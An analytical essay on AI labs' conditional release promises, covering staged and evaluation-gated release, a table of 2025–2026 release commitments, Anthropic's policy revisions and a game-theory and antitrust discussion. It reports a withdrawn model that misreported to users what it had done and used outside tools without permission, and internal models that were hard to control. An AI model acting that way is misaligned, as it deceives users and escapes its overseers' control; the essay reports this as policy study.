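Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, apply worst-case reasoning to a regulator that doesn't know what a company has learned or how little it cares about harm to others. The regulator gets the best guarantee by capping how far the company can expand the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The company may expand more slowly if it has private reasons for caution. The cap addresses the problem of companies that don't bear the losses, but the regulator still needs an initial probability that the technology is harmful.

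### Matching the form to the uncertainty

The four forms of conditional release differ in what a developer can learn and in what it can still do afterwards.

| Form | Information gained | Reversibility | Cost of delay | Dependence on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | How early users behave and what goes wrong in practice | The developer can stop before the next stage, but can't recall weights | Falls on people outside the early group | Low with a few trusted users, then rising |
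| Timed release | None from the date itself | Full until the date, then the same as for any release of that kind | Fixed and known in advance | High on the release date, ready or not |
| Structured access | Continuing records of use and attempted misuse | High, though the developer can't undo harm already done | Low for customers, but some never get full access | High throughout |
| Evaluation-gated release | What the model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack | Full until release | Unpredictable, and possibly long if results stay unclear | Low while the developer withholds the model, often high afterwards |

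Evaluation-gated release fits best when the uncertainty is about what the model can do, because tests can reduce that uncertainty before anyone outside is exposed. This is especially valuable before a developer publishes weights. Tests help less when the uncertainty is about who will misuse the model and how. In that case, structured access lets the developer learn from real use while limiting the harm. The same test results can justify one kind of release and not another. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that a model that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses dangerous requests may be safe enough to offer through a restricted interface, yet is clearly unsafe to publish as open weights.

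Staged access makes sense when the developer is unsure whether defenders are ready, provided the early group includes people who can make the repairs. Timed release is reasonable when the developer understands the danger and knows roughly how long the repairs will take. It is a poor choice when the developer doesn't know how bad the harm could be, because the model will be released on the set date even if no one has found out by then. In that case the developer should keep the model on its own servers, where the harm from a mistake is most likely to be 20 instead of 100.

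## Have labs kept the release dates and conditions they announced?

A well-chosen form of release helps only if the developer does what it announced. Between early 2025 and late 2026, AI companies made enough public promises about releases for outsiders to compare them with what the companies did. The table lists 14 cases. "Condition met" means the company itself judged that its condition was met, because in those cases no outsider had to agree.

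| Date and promise | Condition | Outcome | Days elapsed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Google: report publicly on its models' abilities and risks | Release of a model | Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025, a short report three weeks later, a longer one in late June | About 21, then about 90 | Late |
| February 2025, xAI: publish each Grok model once the next is fully out | A mature successor | Grok 2's weights came out on 23 August 2025; xAI put off Grok 3 | About 187 | Condition changed |
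| OpenAI: an open-weight model, first expected by June 2025 | None | Release on 5 August 2025 | 36 past the end of June | Late |
| 11 July 2025, OpenAI: the same model later, with no new date | More safety tests | Release on 5 August 2025 | 25 | Condition met |
| 23 August 2025, xAI: Grok 3's weights in about six months | None | Release unconfirmed | – | Unclear |
| 7 April 2026, Anthropic: no plan for general availability of Mythos Preview | None | The public got Fable 5, a comparable model with filters, on 9 June | 63 | Kept to the letter |
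| 19 May 2026, Google: Gemini 3.5 Pro "next month" | None | Still missing on 3 September | 107 | Late |
| 28 May 2026, Anthropic: Mythos-level models for all customers within weeks | Stronger safeguards | Release of Fable 5 on 9 June | 12 | Kept |
| 2 June 2026, Anthropic: general release needs safeguards that nobody has yet developed | "Highly robust safeguards" | Release of Fable 5 on 9 June | 7 | Condition met, but open to dispute |
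| 26 June 2026, OpenAI: broad release of GPT-5.6 "in the coming weeks" | No government concerns after more testing | Release on 9 July | 13 | Kept |
| 7 August 2026, OpenAI: a slower release for GPT-6 Astra | Stronger security and safeguards | Release on 3 September | 27 | Condition met |
| 14 August 2026, Z.ai: GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks | None | Release after two weeks | About 14 | Kept |
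| September 2026, OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | An unpublished safety standard | OpenAI scrapped it on 28 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | 50 from scrapping to successor | Unclear |
| 30 September 2026, Google: Gemini 4 Argon "rolling out soon" | Not specified | General release on 13 October | 13 | Kept |

These cases attracted attention, so they are not a fair sample of all releases. Still, the wording of a promise made a large difference to whether it was kept. OpenAI and Google both missed their June dates, while every promise of "soon" or "the coming weeks" was kept, because months would have to pass before anyone could call such a promise broken. Z.ai did better by setting a fixed interval and keeping to it. Companies can also rewrite a general policy instead of missing a date, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

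### Delays for technical and commercial reasons

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced Gemini 3.5 Pro at the company's developer conference on 19 May 2026. "Give us until next month to get it to you," he said, as quoted in TIC's en la Web's *Google prometió Gemini 3.5 Pro para junio* (2026). Google had already released Flash, the smaller and cheaper model in the series.

In late June, Google moved the release of Gemini 3.5 Pro to July. It wanted more feedback from early testers, especially on real business tasks, according to a Business Insider report relayed in IT之家's *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026). Google did not release the model in July either. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) attributes the delay partly to the model's coding ability. By August, the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Google might have shelved the model,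 according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026).

On 3 September, Google's website still listed Gemini 3.5 Pro as "coming soon". *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google had discarded several internal candidates because they did not improve enough on Flash. Google seems never to have released or formally cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro. It released its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to the public 105 days after the end of June.

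Google most likely delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model wasn't good enough. None of these reports mentions misuse. If misuse had been the main worry, Google could have started by releasing the model to a restricted group through Fairwind, a programme for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and organisations that maintain widely used software. It offered a cybersecurity version of Gemini 3.8 Flash that way. The delay was also bad for business, since by September Google's best public model ranked tenth on a closely watched index.

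xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, attached no safety condition to its promises about older Grok models. In February 2025 Musk said that xAI would publish each model's weights once the next version was fully out, and he expected Grok 2's turn to come within a few months. It came on 23 August, when xAI had already launched Grok 4. By the February rule Grok 3 should have followed soon afterwards, but Musk gave it about six more months, which meant late February 2026. Since a release of Grok 3's weights is unconfirmed, the verdict on that promise has to stay open.

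A delay of this kind lets a company keep selling access to a model while it is still competitive. It may also lower the marginal risk of publishing the weights, as other developers catch up. But xAI did not promise any tests before publication, so any safety benefit would have been a by-product of the schedule.

OpenAI first postponed its open-weight model in June 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the release to later in the summer and said an unexpected research result needed a little more time.

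### Delays for safety

OpenAI postponed the same model again on 11 July 2025, a few days before the planned launch, this time citing safety. Analytics Insight reports that Altman wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and did not know how long this would take.

Aidan Clark, the vice-president who oversaw OpenAI's open-model team, gave a broader explanation. In a post that Samaa TV quotes, Clark called the model's abilities phenomenal but wanted time to make it a model OpenAI was "proud of along every axis". The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2, a strong open rival, on the same day, so a sceptic could suspect that OpenAI wanted to improve its model before people compared the two.

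OpenAI's next steps make the safety explanation more believable. It had allowed 14 business days for carrying out METR's recommendations, which is consistent with a delay of 25 days, and it acted on half of what its outside reviewers proposed. OpenAI may have done other work on the model in the same weeks, but it did do the safety work, which is publicly documented. Few of the other delays have evidence this good.

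GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a launch. OpenAI had aimed to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

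The one flagship model that OpenAI abandoned in 2026 failed on honesty and obedience. Both faults concern the model's own behaviour rather than how much it would help an attacker. Making release conditional on evaluations can therefore stop a model for reasons other than misuse risk.

News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra or only delayed it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model, while AP (2026) called the release delayed. Later events support Ray's version. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November and names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor, so OpenAI had skipped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI withheld only the top model of the 6.1 generation; Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2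 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, mentions GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra as earlier launches.

This is hard to classify as a promise kept or broken, because the October date was a plan that reporters uncovered and OpenAI had not published the standard the model failed. Jain's comparison with the predecessor suggests a rule that a new model must not behave worse than the last one. If that is the rule, OpenAI could publish it, and outsiders could ask for the same two comparisons at every launch.

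Outside researchers mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that a developer can train a model to do better on the tests it failed without fixing the underlying fault.

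That warning matters for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released 50 days after it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. Paying customers could use it from the first day, with no early stage for a smaller group. Keverenge reports that early testers complained that the model got into unproductive loops and ended tasks too soon, and that OpenAI believed some testers had missed last-minute improvements. Those complaints are about quality, but when a developer changes a model shortly before launch, outsiders need to know which version went through the safety tests.

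### A delay at the government's request

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the US government's directive took Fable 5 offline. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that only about 20 companies took part, with the government's approval. OpenAI aimed for a broad release "in the coming weeks" and said that officials supported this plan as long as further testing raised no concerns.

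OpenAI would probably have released the model sooner if it had been free to choose. It had judged GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, to be below the Critical level for hacking, and thought the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not with limits this tight. It argued in a blog post that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

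The broad release followed on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, after which OpenAI made "many changes". His description is too vague for outsiders to judge whether those changes strengthened the safeguards. If they did, using the 13 days to make them improved safety as well as relations with Washington.

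OpenAI kept its promise, but it only partly controlled the outcome. The government had not yet worked out how to review new models, and an executive order gave it until August to set up a classified process for assessing their hacking abilities. A developer in that position can't honestly guarantee a date. OpenAI could have said which decisions were the government's and which were its own, so that customers would know whom to hold responsible if the wait grew from weeks to months.

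### Anthropic's four statements about Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had no plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. On 28 May, it said it planned to release models with comparable hacking abilities to all customers within weeks. Its reason, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), was "swift progress" on stronger safeguards.

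Five days later, on 2 June, Anthropic sounded much less ready for general release. It wrote that this would need "highly robust safeguards", which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It added that the safeguards had to be both strong and precise. On 9 June it released Fable 5. Interviewed in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards.

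On the favourable reading, Anthropic kept its word throughout. The April statement covered only Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the public. In May, Anthropic promised comparable models within weeks, and it released one 12 days later. The June statement is harder to reconcile with this reading, but "yet to develop" can mean that the work was unfinished rather than barely begun. Anthropic had made much the same admission in its May update on Project Glasswing, so the June wording may have been out of date.

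The testing supports this reading. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Doing that in the week after 2 June would have required 25 people working full time, so much of the testing had probably already happened when Anthropic wrote that the safeguards did not exist yet.

Fable 5's filters also kept the public from using some of what Mythos could do. A company can build a filter much faster if it blocks nearly a whole subject than if it has to separate defenders' questions from attackers'.

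The same fact also supports a critical reading, in which Anthropic had asked for strong and precise safeguards but launched ones that were imprecise and possibly not strong. The filters blocked nearly all biology at first, and Penn acknowledged to Nolan that they might stop some harmless requests. Their strength was uncertain because the AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had never defined "highly robust" in numbers, so nobody could disprove its claim that it had met the condition.

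The company also had commercial reasons to hurry. Nolan notes that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the release. It charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for the standard version of Opus 4.8. Penn told Nolan that the company wanted to make the model generally accessible "in a safe manner as soon as we could". These facts show that the company had a motive to release the model quickly, but they don't show that this motive changed its decision.

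Anthropic kept its dates but met perhaps half of its stated condition. The launch version plainly missed the company's own standard of precision by blocking too much, although that is safer than blocking too little. This miss is stronger evidence against Anthropic than the government's suspension of Fable 5 three days after the launch, because weaker public models could find the same flaws that the bypass had exposed.

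The episode also shows that a statement about a single named model can commit a company to very little. The public had a model of the same class under another name sixty-three days later, although a reader in April could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would withhold this level of ability for a long time. A promise about a level of ability, such as being able to write working attacks on well-protected software, would have been harder to satisfy by renaming the product.

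### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, two days after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google would, for now, release the model only to a limited group of trusted users. Google's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), promoted the model for coding, office work and cyber defence and described it as "rolling out soon".

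The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's second *Gemini 4 Argon* post (2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. This counts as general availability, although "everyone" in the page's title slightly overstated the access. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, reports that the model went to Pro and Ultra subscribers in the Gemini app and Google's AI search mode.

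The 13 days have at least three plausible explanations. Google may have used them to test safeguards with trusted users. It may have staggered the launch, as companies ordinarily do, to fix faults and add computing capacity before most users got access. Or it may have announced the model early because it needed good news. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the release as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays and a change of leadership at Google DeepMind. SemiAnalysis had suggested in August that Google might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap left by Gemini 3.5 Pro.

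Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons explain the delay, and all of them may be true. "Soon" isn't a test that a model can pass or fail. To support the safety explanation, Google would have to describe what it learned from the early users and what it changed because of it. If a delay attributed to safety leads to no change in the model, its safeguards or who can use it, outsiders can't easily distinguish it from a delay for marketing.

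### The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro report

Companies also promise to publish certain information when they release a model. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that a six-page card followed three weeks later, and that one AI governance expert called it "meager". Google said in May that a more detailed report would come with the final version of the model. It published a longer report in late June, about three months after the public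 could first use the model.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. The lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also complained that the short card lacked substantial detail about external testing, and that Google had refused to confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part.

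Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments. It told Nolan that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks, some by the institute and other outside testers. The reply answered the complaint about the institute but not the one about timing.

The dispute is largely about when a model counts as released. Google had labelled the March version a "preview" and tied its detailed report to the final version. On that view, a company owes the public a full report only when it considers the product finished. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Their definition is better for judging misuse, because a criminal can use a preview as easily as a finished product. If the label determined when the report was due, a company could postpone it indefinitely by continuing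 to call the model a preview.

The lawmakers also asked for a set timetable for future reports, with the names of the outside testers and the dates of their tests. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". A late report means that the public used a model for weeks or months while nobody outside the company could properly check its release. It doesn't prove that the model was unsafe or that the company skipped its tests.

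### Doubts inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released to the public. Those models were far ahead of the ones on sale, and the companies had found them difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff expected to fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. There was also a debate about whether to keep future frontier models entirely internal.

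OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

The reporting gives no figure beyond "many", and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than others do. But the accounts fit what the companies did in public. OpenAI had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its behavior. Anthropic's November pause on general releases fits less closely, because it concerned misuse classifiers and the staff's fears about control go well beyond that.

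Both companies said what they might do, but neither named a date or a finding that would oblige it to act, so neither response is a conditional release commitment. Anthropic's point about internal use is right. Nearly every promise in the table covers only what customers can use, so a company could keep all of those promises while its own staff and software agents worked every day with a model that many of its employees consider unsafe.

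## Why do companies loosen their own conditions?

A company can change a promise to avoid breaking it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, without having paused under it. Anthropic gave its own reasons, but part of the explanation applies to any company that promises to do something expensive later.

### Time inconsistency

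The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce but not the best to follow later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. Once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the money. People foresee this, so they build despite the announcement. The government would have done better if it had been unable to reverse its decision.

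A company that promises to pause at a capability threshold gains trust when it makes the promise, but has to pause only if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. Suppose the promise is worth 3 to the company if people believe it, and there is a 20 percent chance that the company will have to pause. It would lose 10 by pausing and 4 in reputation by breaking the promise.

A company that could not break its promise would gain 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1 on average. A company that can break it will do so, because it would lose 4 by breaking the promise and 10 by keeping it. If outsiders work this out, they won't believe the promise, and the company gains nothing from making it. If they don't, the company gains 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.2 on average, at their expense.

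A close rival gives a company more reason to loosen its conditions. Pausing a release would lose it more customers, because they could switch to the rival, and loosening the conditions may hurt its reputation less, because it can point out that others are releasing similar models. A company may also have learned that its old rule was a bad one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is honestly correcting a mistake or doing what is convenient, and Anthropic's revisions contain some evidence of both.

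### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic once described its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The first version had an escape clause, but only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, had a much wider clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

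The table lists the revisions that most changed what Anthropic had to do. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records many others.

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time models reached the current one |
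| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring the third safety level, ASL-3, to protect weights from sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research, and let the company show unredacted risk reports to 200 staff instead of all regular staff |

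Anthropic made the two 2025 changes just before they mattered, because it first activated its ASL-3 protections that May. It had reasonable arguments for both. Dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels, and the main danger at ASL-3 was that many users would get past the filters, not that one of a few employees would steal the model. But Kydland and Prescott's theory also predicts this timing.

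### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would keep at least its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The more demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations to every developer, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

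Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic reversed its default. It used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic also added duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that covers public and some internal models and explains why the benefits justify the risks. If the argument depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as "hard commitments". If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not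 to delay a model until it has.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its closest competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither promise applies in a close race where some companies are careful and others aren't. Both cover only "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that can automate AI research, and Anthropic no longer promises to delay over weapons or hacking risks.

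Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework has no threshold for hacking. Six weeks after it took effect, the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, its best-known act of restraint, although the framework did not require it to.

The revision of May 2026 is harder to judge. Under the February wording, a model crossed the threshold for new weapons if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately funded team with expert support. Under the new wording, the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Two weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it placed narrowly below the new threshold while accepting that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds close to the February wording, but the revision also lowered the damage the weapon would have to do, from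 far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it. Anthropic also had little to gain by moving the threshold, because crossing it would mainly have required protections of a kind the company already had.

### Karnofsky's reasons

That last point supports one of the main arguments for the rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, thought companies are reluctant to admit they have crossed a threshold when the consequences are severe. Under the old policy, such an admission could have forced Anthropic to pause alone, which he expected to badly hurt the company with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make an unreasonable judgement, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

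Karnofsky also considered some of the old requirements unachievable. The next safety level would probably have required protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would have the abilities that triggered this requirement. Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in that time without something close to a pause, perhaps for years. In his experience, targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He credited the old policy with one such success, the filters against jailbreaks, which many departments had to work together to build.

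He also did not expect one company's pause to alarm governments into acting. He thought a company that cannot show a risk is low may still be far from able to convince others that it is high. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it could no longer argue that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argued that a company that stopped at that point would look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit.

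The argument about honesty is persuasive, but instead of dropping the pause, a company could let an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The argument against pausing alone depends on rivals carrying on, which a company can't know until it pauses.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Most critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had used the old one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the commitment and that Anthropic benefited. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, said that staff had used the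 commitments to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to regulate.

Anthropic says in its defence that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the escape clause made the commitments conditional. But the 2024 clause applied when a rival reached a threshold first, and thezvi notes that Anthropic is now willing to reach one first itself. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, conceded that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this "merits criticism".

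The two sides disagree less than the tone of their dispute suggests. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable for having promised it. They disagree about how much to trust the next promise. thezvi would no longer call Anthropic's plans commitments, only intentions, but promised to admit being wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at real cost.

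Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 is the first serious test of that prediction. It is good evidence that the company's leaders will sometimes accept a costly delay, but much weaker evidence that their written conditions bind them, because no condition in the policy required the pause.

Williams and Freund, who published their analysis through GovAI, were critical at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options if it couldn't build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind, formally keep the promise but use its escape clause, or openly drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third because the second would tempt the company to argue that any added risk was small. They also valued the Risk Reports, especially because they covered internal models.

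But they also expect the change to make it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their promises without adding any transparency. They think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases a very capable model. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They argue that if Anthropic sincerely believes only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation.

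### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still has the strict default that Anthropic gave up. But if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, whereas Anthropic's 2024 clause also applied when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

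The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions, because it makes loosening embarrassing. The comparison with the rival is a weak limit. If the rival's filters stopped half of all dangerous requests, filters that stopped 55 percent would satisfy it. The limit on overall risk is stricter in principle, but once a dangerous model is public, a company can argue that one more adds little risk.

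OpenAI can also take rivals into account without having to announce it. In every ordinary review, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models as one factor in deciding whether safeguards are good enough. The clause allowing this may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time of the Astra delay in August 2026.

### A game between two companies

Both companies' clauses are based on the idea of holding back as long as others do. A simple game shows when that works. Suppose companies A and B each have a model that is dangerous without better safeguards. Every month, each company either holds its model back or releases it. The payoffs are invented and include only what each company gains.

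| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A releases** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A company that releases alone takes its rival's customers. If both release, they split the customers and share the blame for any disaster. In any single month, each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to real AI companies.

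The result can change if the contest goes on for many months. Suppose each company holds back until it finds that the other has released, and then releases too. A company that releases first gets 5 a month instead of 3 until its rival responds, and 1 a month afterwards. Let *q* be the chance that the contest continues for another month, and *k* the number of months before the rival notices and responds. Holding back is at least as good as releasing first when *q*ᵏ ≥ 1/2.

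If *q* is 0.9, the arrangement is stable as long as each company can catch the other cheating within six months. If *q* is only 0.7 because one breakthrough could soon settle the race, even two months is too slow. Companies therefore need to detect cheating sooner when AI is advancing faster.

Companies can easily detect a rival's public release, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the rival is already using a dangerous model internally, perhaps to build the next one, or whether its advertised safeguards work. Karnofsky doubted that Anthropic could learn enough about its rivals' safeguards, or even their unreleased models, to make stronger promises that depended on them.

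Reducing the profit from releasing alone would also help. If lawsuits or a government recall cut that payoff from 5 to 2, each company would prefer to hold back whenever it was at least 50 percent sure that the other would. With more competitors, it is harder to be confident that all of them will hold back. If four rivals are each 80 percent likely to do so, independently of one another, the chance that all four will is only 41 percent.

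Karnofsky rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He thought some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity to overtake them. In the game, such a company would rather both sides released than both held back, so no conditional promise would persuade it to wait.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But both companies have shown interest in a joint arrangement. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). Lawfare quotes an Anthropic essay in which the company said it expected to slow down or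 pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". That promise depends on a means of verification that the companies don't yet have.

### The antitrust problem

The companies would have to talk to each other to reach such an arrangement, and American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the renamed xAI) in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs point mainly to 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals.

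The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, so a policy like Anthropic's, which one company writes and applies alone, is fairly safe from their argument even if it depends on what rivals do. Publicly welcoming an essay also seems weak evidence of a deal. A pact with fixed release dates, mutual inspection and penalties for cheating would be much easier to challenge. Those features would make joint restraint stable in the same way they make a price-fixing cartel stable.

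Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it said price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could reply that they want to agree on safety standards, which courts often treat more leniently. But an agreement to delay products restricts competition more directly than an exchange of test results does.

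Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing antitrust law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A Lawfare contributor responds that uncertainty about the law is enough to discourage companies from cooperating, whatever a court would eventually decide.

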